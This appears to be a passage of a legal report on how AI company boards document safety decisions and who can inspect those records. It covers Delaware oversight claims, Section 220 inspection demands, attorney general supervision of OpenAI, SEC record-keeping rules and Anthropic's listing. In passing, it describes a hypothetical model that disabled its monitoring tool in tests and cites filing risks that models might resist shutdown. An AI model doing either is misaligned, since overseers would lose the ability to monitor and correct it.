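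A Stanford Law School post treats a breach of the California law as one factor in an oversight claim, not as proof of bad faith by itself. By its account, there is a bad-faith problem if a board heard legal advice about the law and ignored it, but not if no lawyer ever told the board about the law. That seems too generous to the uninformed board. If legal compliance is mission critical, a board with no arrangement for hearing about it could face a claim that it had no oversight system.

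Doubt about what the law requires will often protect directors. In October 2026 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit against directors of the biotechnology company Illumina, who had completed an acquisition despite a European order to wait. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger* (2026) explains that Europe's top court later ruled that the regulators had lacked jurisdiction. The directors had also taken extensive legal advice and believed the order was invalid, so the judge saw the closing as a business decision about an uncertain legal risk. An AI company's board would have a similar defence if it took advice on whether a release complied with its framework and recorded that it had done so.

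### Few people can sue

Oversight claims occasionally survive a motion to dismiss. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery allowed a claim that directors of the drug maker Teligent had no oversight system, but dismissed a claim that they ignored warnings, as Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) reports. According to the National Law Review, a claim about Regions, a bank, survived even though the directors had taken some steps after a former in-house lawyer warned them that overdraft fees were illegal. Claims that get this far can be expensive to settle. Bloomberg Government's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) lists settlements of $111 million at the drug distributor Cencora and $190 million at Meta.

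Those are exceptions, and at an unlisted company it is also harder to find a plaintiff. Only stockholders can normally sue on a company's behalf. Larkfield's stockholders are venture funds, some of which may have partners on the board, and employees, who may not want to sue their employer. An employee who holds only unexercised stock options isn't yet a stockholder. A listed company has thousands of potential plaintiffs, including pension funds like those that sued Boeing.

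A later listing doesn't fully solve this, because Delaware generally requires the plaintiff to have owned shares at the time of the disputed conduct. People who first bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 therefore couldn't ordinarily sue over how its board handled a 2024 model release. That would be left to investors and employees who already held stock.

State attorneys general are the main enforcers of directors' duties at the OpenAI Foundation, which has no stockholders. SpaceX has stockholders, but Texas law presumes that its directors act in good faith. Plaintiffs have to show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law, according to Bloomberg Government.

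### What "the board discussed safety" proves

The oversight duty gives directors a strong incentive to keep a record but doesn't require one. Judges ask whether the board tried to monitor the risk, which directors may prove by testifying. But a company would much rather win before anyone testifies, and to do that it needs documents. Because of the first Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal advised boards to document their oversight in a form they can hand to stockholders, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021). Meson went further on the same blog in 2026, calling the record "the condition of legal protection".

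None of these rulings sets a minimum wording for minutes. A bare entry that the board "discussed safety" would help rebut an allegation that the subject never came up, but it wouldn't show whether the board heard about safety regularly, what the directors learned or whether anyone followed up. After the first Boeing ruling, a court might also ask which kind of safety the directors discussed.

Larkfield's minutes are a little better, since they record that management presented the test results and that the directors asked questions. The slide deck shows that the directors saw an amber light. That looks like one of Zurn's yellow flags, so an ignored-warnings claim would probably fail. The minutes also prove that the directors knew about the tests. If the safety team's memo had been in the board papers, the minutes would help a plaintiff show that the directors had read a specific warning and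 voted for release anyway.

A no-system claim would depend on what happened at other meetings. If Larkfield's board heard about safety only when the chief executive's staff decided to include a slide on it, the company would resemble Blue Bell. It would have a much stronger defence if minutes from several meetings showed a standing report on model testing and a date for management to come back on the monitoring problem. The minutes wouldn't need to record anyone's arguments. The board therefore has an incentive to document its process, but an investigator could still learn very little from the minutes about why the five directors voted yes.

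Courts assess each director's liability separately, so the two who voted no have a particular reason to ask for their names in the minutes.

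## Who outside the boardroom can inspect its records?

Stockholders who bring oversight claims mostly get board minutes and papers through Section 220 of Delaware's corporate statute. It gives stockholders the right to inspect a company's books and records for a purpose connected with owning its shares, whether or not the company is listed. Customers, journalists and other members of the public have no such right.

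Suppose one of Larkfield's engineers exercised her stock options, left in April and now holds a few thousand shares. She has heard that the new model disabled its monitoring tool in tests, and she wants to know what the directors had seen when they voted to release it.

### How Palantir had to open its emails

Until 2025 the statute didn't define "books and records", so judges decided case by case what the phrase covered. The leading case for unlisted technology companies concerned Palantir, a data-analysis software company, before it went public. KT4 Partners, an investment firm, had first bought shares around 2003 and held a stake worth an estimated $60 million. A contract gave KT4 and other large investors the right to inspect Palantir's records.

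The relationship broke down in 2015, when Palantir's chief executive accused KT4's principal of stealing intellectual property. In August 2016 KT4 asked to see records under the contract, and Palantir replied that it was reviewing the request. On 1 September Palantir amended the contract to raise the number of shares an investor needed to inspect records from five million to ten million. KT4 had about 5.7 million. Palantir sued KT4 the same day, and KT4 relied on Section 220 instead.

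The Court of Chancery agreed that KT4 could investigate the amendments but refused to order Palantir to hand over emails about them. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that refusal. Palantir had repeatedly failed to hold annual stockholder meetings, and KT4 had evidence that the company made the disputed changes by email. Palantir conceded on appeal that it had no documents about the amendments other than emails and the amendments themselves.

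Chief Justice Strine (2019) wrote in *KT4 Partners LLC v. Palantir Technologies Inc* that a company that documents its actions through minutes, resolutions and official letters can probably satisfy a stockholder with those alone. But a company that conducts formal business by email "cannot use its own choice of medium to keep shareholders in the dark". Even so, informal material remained "the exception and not the rule" under the old law, according to the law firm Morris James's (2026) note on a suit against the advertising company The Trade Desk.

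### From demand to order

Larkfield's engineer must first make a written demand under oath. The demand must be made in good faith and for a proper purpose, and it must describe both the purpose and the records she wants with "reasonable particularity". The records must also be "specifically related" to the purpose. Larkfield then has five business days to respond. If it refuses or does not reply, she can sue in the Court of Chancery, where the trial usually takes a day or less.

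Small mistakes can invalidate a demand to inspect records. Mitchell (2026), in *Thomas Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc*, rejected three of the four demands that a former consultant had sent to a healthcare company. Thomas Keesling sent two of them before he owned any shares and didn't make the third under oath. He had asked to exercise his options in April 2025, but he became a stockholder only when the board approved the request at the end of September. These cases are supposed to take 60 to 90 days, but Keesling, who sent his one valid demand in November 2025, didn't get a ruling until the following August.

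A proper purpose must relate to the engineer's interest as a stockholder, so a general concern about AI safety doesn't qualify. The two standard examples are valuing her shares and investigating possible mismanagement. To investigate, she must show a "credible basis" for suspecting wrongdoing, which Delaware courts call the lowest possible burden of proof. In 2020 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a stockholder doesn't have to show that the suspected wrongdoing would support a winnable lawsuit, which matters because few oversight claims succeed.

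After two 2025 rulings, stockholders still needed only limited evidence to inspect company records, according to *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, a Vinson & Elkins memo by Holmes, Crough and colleagues. Delaware's Supreme Court revived a demand on Amazon because pending lawsuits and investigations had advanced beyond untested allegations, though no court had decided their merits. In a case about the media company Paramount, a judge accepted press reports that relied on anonymous sources. The Supreme Court affirmed the ruling by three votes to two and let the stockholder use evidence that emerged after the demand, according to A&O Shearman's *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules*.

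The Paramount ruling could be particularly useful against AI companies, since much of what outsiders know about their internal disputes comes from anonymous staff. If a reputable newspaper reported that Larkfield's managers had kept the safety team's memo from the board, the engineer would probably have the credible basis she needs. A report that the board had knowingly taken a commercial risk would help her less, because a bad business decision isn't in itself wrongdoing.

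### What the 2025 amendment changed

On 25 March 2025 Delaware replaced the open-ended phrase "books and records" in Section 220 of its corporate law with a closed list of nine categories. The new rules cover demands made after 17 February 2025. Investors challenged other parts of the same act, and the state's Supreme Court upheld them in February 2026. *New Day, New Rules*, by Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, notes that the challenge did not include Section 220.

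Two categories bear directly on board deliberation. One covers minutes of board and committee meetings, together with records of any action that the board or committee took. The other covers materials that the company gave the board or a committee in connection with such an action. The remaining categories are:

- the certificate of incorporation;
- the current bylaws;
- minutes of stockholder meetings, and stockholders' written consents, from the past three years;
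- communications to stockholders generally from the past three years;
- annual financial statements for the past three years;
- agreements that give particular stockholders certain control rights;
- directors' and officers' independence questionnaires.

Emails, texts and chat messages are not on the list, but a stockholder can seek them in two ways. If the company lacks certain listed records, including board minutes, the court can order it to produce their "functional equivalent", though only as far as is "necessary and essential" to the stockholder's purpose. Otherwise, she must show a "compelling need" for the extra records and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that those specific records are necessary and essential. Before the amendment, she only had to prove her case on the balance of probabilities.

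Once Larkfield's board has approved its minutes, the engineer's position is roughly as follows.

| Record | Can she inspect it? |
|---|---|
| Approved minutes | Yes |
| Final slide deck | Yes, because the directors received it for this vote |
| Earlier drafts, including the red traffic light | Only with a compelling need |
| Safety team's memo | Only with a compelling need, because the directors never received it |
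| Signal thread | Only with a compelling need, and the messages no longer exist |
| AI notetaker's transcript | Unclear. She could argue that it records an action of the board, and Larkfield would reply that the minutes already do |

The amendment also limits what she can do with the documents. Larkfield may impose reasonable restrictions on confidentiality, use and distribution, so she usually can't publish what the board knew. It may also black out passages that don't specifically relate to her purpose. If she later sues over the same subject, the law treats everything Larkfield produced as part of her complaint, so she can't quote one damaging line and leave out its context. Before 2025, judges set such limits, and in the Palantir case the Supreme Court loosened one that had confined KT4 to suing in the Court of Chancery.

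### How a court read the new terms

The legislature left most of the new terms undefined. *Moran v. Unation, Inc* (Wright, 2025) was the first decision to interpret them in detail. Wright is a magistrate in the Court of Chancery, so a losing party can ask one of the court's judges to review the decision.

Robert Moran was a former chief executive of Unation, an unlisted company that runs an events and ticketing platform, and its largest outside stockholder. He had paid $6 a share, and Unation later sold stock at $3. He alleged that the chairman had withheld detailed financial information from him even while he ran the company. He demanded twelve categories of records. The chairman refused in writing, but Unation never sent a lawyer to court, so Wright took Moran's well-pleaded allegations as true.

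Wright read the requirements for the demand generously, treating a description as reasonably particular if it lets the company understand why the stockholder wants to inspect and what sort of documents to look for. Wright thought the legislature's requirement that records be "specifically related" to the purpose left the old law unchanged. The stockholder still gets the records essential to her purpose, and the inspection stops once she has enough.

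Wright set two conditions for a document to count as a functional equivalent of a missing record. It must contain substantially the same information as the record, alone or combined with other documents, and it must let a reasonable reader learn substantially the same things, or draw substantially the same conclusions, as the record would have. Tax returns, valuation papers and a table of who owned the company's shares could together stand in for annual financial statements.

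Moran couldn't prove that Unation had no minutes, because Unation hadn't appeared to answer questions. Wright inferred that some or all of the core records didn't exist, because a company would otherwise have little reason to deny them to its own chief executive. The resulting order covered any document that reflected the board's "deliberations, decisions, or actions". This is much broader than minutes and would plainly include emails in which directors argued about a vote.

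Wright borrowed the meaning of "compelling need" from cases about lawyers' confidential work. The records must be pivotal to the stockholder's purpose, and the stockholder must be unable to get the information from the listed records or another source. In a footnote, Wright doubted that this test adds anything to the requirement that records be necessary and essential. The standard of proof is still demanding, because clear and convincing evidence must make a claim highly probable and free from serious doubt.

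Wright rejected a strict reading of "specific records" that would require a stockholder to identify a memo by its author, recipients, date and subject line. An outsider rarely knows those details, so she would need extensive discovery just to make her request. Larkfield's engineer could therefore ask for the safety team's reports on the monitoring problem without knowing that a nine-page memo exists.

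These definitions come from a case in which Unation did not take part, and Wright was openly trying not to reward it for that. A contested case will probably be harder for the stockholder. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Final Post-Trial Order* in a suit against GenScript found that the plaintiff had failed to prove either a compelling need or, by clear and convincing evidence, that the extra records were necessary. GenScript had already handed over everything on the statutory list.

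### Full minutes keep messages out of reach

The amendment gives companies a reason to keep proper minutes. If Larkfield has them, the engineer must prove a compelling need before she can see any messages. If it doesn't, the court can order substitutes, which may reveal far more than minutes would have. Larkfield's general counsel left out who argued what, but the transcript includes names and reasons, as did the Signal thread.

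Holmes and colleagues advise companies to keep detailed minutes and attach key board materials, partly to weaken any claim that a stockholder needs the emails. When a stockholder demands records, they recommend producing the formal ones and resisting requests for anything else. Reed Smith, a law firm writing for investors, also wants companies to keep proper records, because a company without them may have to produce a broader set of substitutes.

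The short minutes that lawyers recommend are still fairly safe. The statutory test is whether the company has minutes, whatever their quality, so Larkfield's two pages probably rule out functional equivalents. But thin minutes would help the engineer show a compelling need. Larkfield's minutes record that management presented the test results but omit the results themselves, and the slide deck shows only an amber light. If she were investigating what managers had kept from the board, she could argue that no listed record contains the answer.

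Keesling's case suggests that courts don't always order companies to produce substitutes for missing formal records. World Class Health had a sole director, and the evidence didn't show that he had formally approved the acquisition Keesling asked about. Mitchell mentioned the functional-equivalent rule but ordered the company only to produce any formal records or certify that none existed. Keesling, who represented himself, got no emails or text messages. This may be because the rule lets other records replace missing minutes of a meeting, and a sole director may never have held one. If other judges take that view, a board that settles matters informally could be better protected from inspection than one that meets but forgets to take minutes. That would be hard to reconcile with the Palantir ruling.

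The amendment also leaves a gap for board papers. A court can order a substitute for missing minutes, but the rule doesn't cover papers the board never received. When Larkfield's chief executive kept the safety memo from the directors, he also kept it out of the records that stockholders can ordinarily inspect. The oversight duty discourages this, since a board that hears only what managers choose to pass on starts to resemble Blue Bell's.

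### Can employees sign the right away?

Start-ups sometimes put a waiver of inspection rights in stock option paperwork. Keesling's option agreement had one in Section 15, under the heading "Waiver of Statutory Information Rights". Mitchell found the waiver's wording clear but refused to enforce it, because Delaware law also requires a waiver to be knowing and voluntary.

That second requirement comes from a 2021 case in which Delaware's Supreme Court enforced a waiver of a different stockholder right. The stockholders there were sophisticated, had lawyers and bargaining power, and received something valuable in return. Keesling had no lawyer, and nobody had negotiated Section 15 or discussed it with him. He was an accomplished healthcare executive, but Mitchell didn't treat that as experience with investments. Keesling also seemed unsure what he owned, and such a stockholder is "poorly positioned"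 to give up the right that would help him find out.

The ruling should help ordinary employees of AI companies, who usually receive the same standard forms. Larkfield's engineer could make nearly all of Keesling's arguments. A senior executive whose lawyer negotiated her stock package would have more trouble making them. But the ruling is only a magistrate's report. Mitchell accepted that a clear waiver can bind a stockholder in some circumstances, and other Delaware judges have left open whether anyone can waive Section 220 rights at all.

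A company may also obtain a release when it buys back shares. Nikita Bernstein, a co-founder of the science-video company MyJoVE, sold 889,679 of his shares back to it for $2.5 million in July 2025 and released it from all claims he "ever had or now has". He kept other shares, and that September he demanded records about the election of new directors in April. In *Bernstein v. MyJoVE Corporation*, Hume (2026) held that the release barred the suit, even though it didn't mention Section 220 and Bernstein said he had learned of the elections only afterwards. Unlike Keesling, Bernstein had a lawyer during the buyback talks.

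Despite the release, Bernstein could still sue on the company's behalf over the same events, but he couldn't use Section 220 to gather evidence first, which is a serious handicap in an oversight claim. The release didn't cover events after he signed it. AI companies that offer to buy back employees' shares could use similar wording, and an employee who sold only some of her shares could then lose the right to investigate earlier safety decisions.

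Investors who hold their stake through another company are in a weaker position. Some people invest in unlisted AI companies through a limited liability company (LLC) that a fund manager sets up to hold the shares. They own part of the LLC and generally aren't stockholders of the AI company. Their rights to inspect the LLC's own records are also easier to remove. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Bengson v. Elevate RCM Holdings, LLC* describes a 2026 ruling that enforced a waiver of inspection rights against sophisticated LLC members. The court acknowledged support for the view that the corporate right under Section 220 may be mandatory.

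### California's competing rule

Larkfield's engineer works in San Francisco, so she might prefer California law. Section 1601 of the state's Corporations Code lets shareholders inspect accounting books and the minutes of the board and its committees. It expressly covers companies formed elsewhere if they keep records in California or have their main office there. On its face, that includes Larkfield, OpenAI and Anthropic.

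Delaware's Court of Chancery rejected this approach in *JUUL Labs v. Grove* (2020). Juul, the e-cigarette maker, was a Delaware corporation based in San Francisco. Daniel Grove had signed a stock option exercise agreement that appeared to waive his Section 220 rights, so he demanded records under section 1601 instead. The court held that inspection rights are part of a company's internal affairs, which are governed by the law of its state of incorporation. Otherwise, a company with offices in many states could owe its stockholders different rights in each one. The court therefore limited Grove to Delaware law and didn't decide whether his waiver was valid.

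A Delaware trial court's ruling doesn't bind California's courts. In 1983 a California appeal court let a stockholder of a Delaware company use California's similar rule on stockholder lists, reasoning that inspection was not a matter of internal affairs. The engineer could try the same argument, but Larkfield would probably respond as Juul did, by going to court in Delaware. Many companies' charters also require such disputes to be heard there.

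Section 1601 might not be worth fighting over. It would get her the minutes, which Section 220 already covers, and accounting records beyond the annual statements, but it doesn't mention board papers, emails or messages. It might still attract a stockholder who has signed away her Delaware rights, as Grove apparently had. Under the code, a company's articles or bylaws can't limit this right, but the code doesn't address whether a private agreement can.

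### Demands on AI companies

No court appears to have ruled on a Section 220 demand about model safety at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Stockholders may have made such demands without the public knowing, because a demand starts as a private letter and normally becomes public only if the company refuses and the stockholder sues. The closest precedent involves Palantir, which now markets much of its software as AI, but that dispute was about investors' contractual rights.

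Large investors often don't need to sue because they can negotiate contractual rights to information, as KT4 did. But Palantir's amendments show how quickly a company can change such a contract when enough other investors agree. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds shares, so it could presumably use Section 220, as could the OpenAI Foundation with the company it controls. Both can also replace directors, which gives them a much stronger way to get answers.

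SpaceX's stockholders must rely on Texas law, which is stricter about messages. Since 2025 it has excluded emails and texts from inspection unless the message itself carries out a corporate action. To inspect records, a stockholder must also have held shares for at least six months or own at least 5% of the company.

Google DeepMind's London company has no outside shareholders, and British law gives shareholders no general right to read directors' minutes. An Alphabet stockholder could use Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law to seek the subsidiary's records if Alphabet has them or could obtain them through its control of the subsidiary. The stockholder would still need a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing and would be limited to the same closed list of records.

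### What attorneys general can see at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation has no stockholders, so nobody can use a stockholder's rights to inspect its records. Supervision by state attorneys general partly makes up for this. California's attorney general can investigate whether a charity is following its stated purposes, and can order the charity, its officers and other people or companies to produce books, papers and documents. That power also covers charities formed in other states that operate in California.

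Unlike a stockholder using Section 220, an attorney general investigating a charity isn't limited to a closed list of records, and can ask for emails and messages as well as minutes without showing a compelling need. But the inquiry has to concern the charity and its purposes, and the attorney general decides whether to open one. Stockholders can't force an investigation, and the public may never see the findings.

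OpenAI needed Delaware and California not to block its restructuring before it could go ahead in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a Statement of No Objection that set out commitments OpenAI had made. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company that covers many of the same commitments.

Under the Delaware statement, the Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation and keeps its power to halt a release. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The chair may attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receive the same safety information as the company's directors. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also give Jennings advance notice of significant changes to its corporate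 governance.

The notice requirement would alert Jennings if OpenAI tried to weaken the committee, but it doesn't cover decisions to release particular models. Neither document appears to require OpenAI to send the attorneys general minutes regularly, or to set rules for how the committee records its discussions. If either office wanted to know why the committee had allowed a model's release, it would have to ask and, if OpenAI refused, use its investigative powers.

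The committee's position inside the Foundation should make that easier. Its minutes and papers are a charity's own records, and the chair's right to attend the company's meetings may also give the Foundation some of the company's safety papers. Anthropic has no charity above it, so attorneys general can't supervise its board in this way, though they can still investigate the company under other laws, such as consumer protection law.

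## Do the securities laws' rules on business messages cover AI companies?

US securities law requires stockbrokers and investment advisers to keep their business messages, including those between colleagues, and firms that failed to do so have paid more than $2 billion in penalties since 2021. A company that builds AI models is normally neither a stockbroker nor an investment adviser, even after it lists its shares. These rules therefore don't stop its staff from using chats that delete themselves, which stockholders and attorneys general can't obtain once they are gone.

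### What brokers and advisers must keep

Rule 17a-4, an SEC rule under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, applies to broker-dealers, which are firms in the business of trading securities for customers or for themselves. A broker-dealer must keep all communications it sends or receives "relating to its business as such", including internal memos, for at least three years (*Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations). It must keep its minute books for as long as the firm or any successor exists, whereas Delaware's corporate law sets no period for keeping them.

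The rule also requires firms' electronic storage systems either to log every change and deletion with a time stamp or to use a format that nobody can overwrite or erase. Firms must be able to produce records for SEC examiners immediately. Whether the rule covers a message depends on its subject, not the device it was sent from, so it covers a WhatsApp message about a trade sent from a banker's own phone but not one about lunch.

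Rule 204-2 binds investment advisers, which are firms paid to manage other people's investments or advise on them, if they are registered with the SEC or ought to be. Its list of messages is narrower. According to the eCFR's *Books and records to be maintained by investment advisers*, an adviser must keep written communications about:

- recommendations and advice, whether given or only proposed;
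- the receipt or delivery of money and securities;
- orders to buy or sell securities;
- the performance of the portfolios it manages.

The adviser must keep them for at least five years from the end of the financial year in which it made the last entry.

If Larkfield were a broker-dealer and its board had been debating a risky trading product, the company would have had to keep both the safety team's memo and the Signal thread for three years. Turning on the one-week timer would have been a breach even if no one had threatened to sue.

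### The $2.3 billion crackdown

In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities, the bank's broker-dealer subsidiary, agreed to pay $125 million for failing to keep staff messages, according to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021). Between at least January 2018 and November 2020, employees had often discussed securities business by text, WhatsApp and personal email, which lawyers call off-channel communication, and the firm had kept none of these messages. A related settlement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, brought the total to $200 million, according to Shearman & Sterling's *SEC And CFTC Bring $200 Million Settled Action Against Financial Institution*.

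Companies that settle with the SEC usually neither admit nor deny its findings, but JPMorgan admitted the facts and that it had broken the law. Employees across the firm used their own phones for business messages, and nobody hid it. They included managing directors and other senior supervisors who were supposed to enforce the policy.

During those years, the firm also answered SEC subpoenas, often without searching employees' personal devices. It acknowledged that this had deprived investigators of evidence, sometimes permanently.

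The SEC opened more investigations and invited other firms to report themselves. In September 2022 sixteen firms agreed to pay more than $1.1 billion in total. The SEC later brought cases against advisers too, including the hedge fund manager Senvest, which paid $6.5 million in April 2024. Some of Senvest's senior officers had set their phones to delete messages after thirty days. Several settlements also required the firm to hire an independent compliance consultant for two years and report any employees it disciplined, according to *Investment Adviser Recordkeeping Requirements* (2026), a letter to the SEC from two trade bodies, the Investment Adviser Association and the Investment Company Institute.

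### The SEC changes its mind

Enforcement slowed considerably after the Trump administration appointed new leadership at the SEC in 2025. AltsWire's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules* quotes the new chairman, Paul Atkins, calling the agency's handling of the matter "not the way a regulator should act".

In April 2026 the SEC (2026) counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since October 2021, the start of its 2022 financial year. It said the cases had identified "no direct investor harm" and were a misallocation of its resources.

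That criticism seems fair about priorities but weaker as an argument against keeping messages, because an investigator who finds that a firm has lost three years of texts usually can't tell whether they would have shown harm. The 2021 settlement and the 2026 statement both describe this gap in the evidence, but the SEC first blamed the firm for it and later blamed its own earlier leadership for pursuing cases without evidence of harm.

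The industry mainly complains that firms are liable however hard they try to comply. The two trade bodies describe a "near strict liability standard" and list precautions that firms had already taken, such as issuing work phones, monitoring messages and disciplining staff. The only firm they cite for those precautions, the investment bank Qatalyst, reported itself and paid no penalty, so it isn't the best example of excessive punishment. The bodies want a safe harbour, which would protect a firm with reasonable policies even if some messages weren't kept.

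SIFMA (2025), the securities industry's main trade association, had already proposed a safe harbour and a cut in the messages that firms must keep. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, SIFMA contends that the rules were originally meant to retain formal, client-facing communications on matters of business substance. The two adviser bodies likewise object to storing large volumes of internal messages that are "preliminary, deliberative, or duplicative", which are the messages an outsider would want when trying to find out why a company took a risk.

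The SEC seems likely to grant at least some of this. *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (ThinkAdvisor, 2026) reports that the agency's July 2026 agenda included two proposals on record-keeping, one of which would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such". On 30 November, Corso (2026) reported in *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* that the agency had told the White House it could soon propose lighter duties for advisers. Both existing rules remain in force for now. Anyone hoping to extend them to AI developers would be asking an agency that is already working to narrow them for banks.

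### Why an AI developer falls outside

OpenAI sells access to models. It doesn't trade securities for customers, and it isn't in the business of advising people on investments. It sells its own shares to investors, but that doesn't ordinarily make a company a broker or dealer. These definitions don't depend on a company's size or the danger of its products.

Being publicly listed doesn't make a company subject to Rule 17a-4 either. Alphabet has been public for more than two decades, and the rule doesn't require it to keep engineers' chats about Gemini. If an AI company opened a brokerage, the rule would apply to the brokerage but not to the research staff. JPMorgan's settlement similarly concerned the subsidiary that dealt in securities.

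Meson's CLS Blue Sky Blog post on AI records cites the crackdown as a reason companies in regulated industries can't simply purge their business records. The limit to regulated industries matters because an AI company whose staff used Signal would not be breaking the rule that JPMorgan broke, though its lawyers may well cite the JPMorgan case when they tell staff to stay off the app.

### A director who works for an investor

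Rule 204-2 can indirectly cover some board members' messages at an unlisted AI company. Venture capital firms often put a partner on the board of a company they invest in, and a firm that is a registered adviser has to keep certain messages that its partners send and receive.

Many venture firms aren't registered, because the law exempts advisers that manage only venture capital funds. They file a shorter report with the SEC, and Rule 204-2 doesn't apply to them. Some of the largest have registered anyway so they can invest more freely. Andreessen Horowitz, which led the first funding round at Thinking Machines Lab, registered in 2019.

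Rule 204-2 probably wouldn't require anyone to keep the Larkfield director's message that she would have voted against release if a competitor weren't launching, even if she were a partner at a registered adviser. The message explained her vote as a director and didn't recommend buying or selling anything. The adviser would also have a good argument that the message wasn't its communication, since a director owes her duties to the company on whose board she sits.

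The answer changes if she writes to her own firm, "The monitoring problem is worse than the slide suggests, so we should skip the next funding round." That is investment advice she proposes to give the fund, so the adviser would have to keep the message for five years, even if she sent it from her own phone. The adviser might also have to keep a message about how a delayed release would affect the fund's returns, because the rule covers portfolio performance.

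An adviser that votes its clients' shares must also keep any document it created that was material to deciding how to vote, which could include a memo on whether to re-elect Larkfield's chief executive as a director. This doesn't cover the partner's own vote at a board meeting, because a director's vote doesn't belong to the fund. The rule's requirement to preserve minute books applies to the adviser's own minutes, so it doesn't cover Larkfield's.

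An adviser may keep more messages than the rules require. Since the crackdown, many firms archive everything on approved apps and ban other apps, so a partner at such a firm is less likely to join a Signal group. But the archive would belong to the adviser. SEC examiners could read it, while Larkfield's engineer has no right to see it, and Larkfield's other directors could go on deleting their copies.

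The rule would tend to preserve what an investor thought a safety problem meant for the investment, but the safety argument itself only if someone repeated it in that context.

### What reporting companies must record

Listed companies must follow different rules, which cover accounts and disclosures to investors. Section 13(b)(2)(A) of the Exchange Act requires a reporting company to keep books and records that, in reasonable detail, "accurately and fairly reflect the transactions and dispositions of the assets" of the company. Congress added this requirement in 1977 after investigators found that large companies had been hiding bribes in their accounts.

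Suppose Larkfield paid the customer with the damaged database $200,000 to keep quiet and booked the payment as marketing. A reporting company that did this would violate Section 13(b)(2)(A), even though the sum is tiny compared with its revenue. The board's ninety-minute argument over the release involved no transaction or transfer of assets, so the section does not require the company to write it up or keep the chat about it.

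A companion provision requires internal accounting controls, such as checks that managers have authorised each payment. In its case against SolarWinds over the 2020 hack, the SEC argued that the company's code and databases were assets, so weak cybersecurity was a failure of accounting controls. A federal judge in New York rejected the argument in 2024 because the provision concerns financial accounting, and the SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. Treating a tool for monitoring AI models as an accounting control would face the same objection.

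The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify the company's periodic reports, and management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. The SEC's seven-year retention rule binds the outside auditor and covers papers connected with the audit, so it would rarely cover records of a dispute about model testing. People sometimes mistake it for a general retention rule under the Act. The Act's criminal penalties for destroying records to obstruct an investigation do apply to unlisted companies.

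Safety discussions fit better under disclosure controls, the procedures that bring information to the people who decide what the company must tell investors. In 2023 the game publisher Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle SEC charges that included failing to collect and analyse employees' complaints of workplace misconduct for disclosure purposes. The SEC didn't have to show that any particular disclosure was false. On the same reasoning, a listed AI company might need a reliable way to get a memo like the Larkfield safety team's to its disclosure lawyers. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce objected at the time that the theory had no clear limit, and the current SEC seems unlikely to pursue it against an AI company.

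The rule on director resignations comes closest to exposing boardroom arguments. If a director of a reporting company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows this, the company must report the resignation within four business days, describing the disagreement and filing any letter the director wrote about it. The rule doesn't apply to a director who objects but stays on the board. If one of Larkfield's two dissenters resigned over the release, Larkfield would have to explain the dispute publicly only if it were listed.

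Reporting companies must also state each year how many times the board met and describe the board's role in overseeing risk. These disclosures concern process, so a company can make them without saying what anyone thought about a model.

### When a private company must start reporting

A company can't always choose when these rules begin to apply. Under section 12(g) of the Exchange Act, a company with more than $10 million in assets must register a class of its shares with the SEC once it has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who aren't accredited investors. Accredited investors are institutions and people who meet tests of wealth, income or financial knowledge. The company must register within 120 days after the end of the financial year in which it meets these conditions. It must then file regular reports even if its shares never trade on an exchange.

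Most large start-ups can stay below the limit. Until 2012 it was 500 holders of any kind, which put pressure on Facebook to go public. Congress then raised the limit and stopped counting people who received their shares under an employee pay plan in a sale exempt from registration. A vehicle that holds shares for many investors normally counts as one holder, unless the company knows that the vehicle is mainly meant to avoid the limit.

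In a hypothetical case, Larkfield's stockholders are 60 venture funds, 150 wealthy individuals, 900 employees who exercised options, and one pooled vehicle with 400 investors of its own. More than 1,500 people and funds have money in the shares, but section 12(g) counts only 211 holders because it excludes the employees and treats the pooled vehicle as one holder. The holder count seems unlikely to force OpenAI to start reporting before it chooses to list.

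### What listing changed at Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) announced that its registration statement took effect on 18 November 2026. Its reporting duties began then, including the duty to keep accurate books under section 13(b)(2)(A). The SEC's transition rules give a newly public company until its second annual report to assess its financial controls.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) shows that the company did not qualify as an "emerging growth company", a status that would have relaxed some of the rules for up to five years. Like SpaceX, it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. A limited liability company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The Nasdaq exemptions for controlled companies do not cover the rules on books, records and disclosure.

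Anthropic's IPO filing has made far more about its safety risks public. Nearly a third of its 335 pages cover risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These include the possibility that models resist being shut down, and that new models arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them. Anthropic also told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. Investors therefore know that these debates happen, but the company didn't have to describe any one of them or say who had disagreed.

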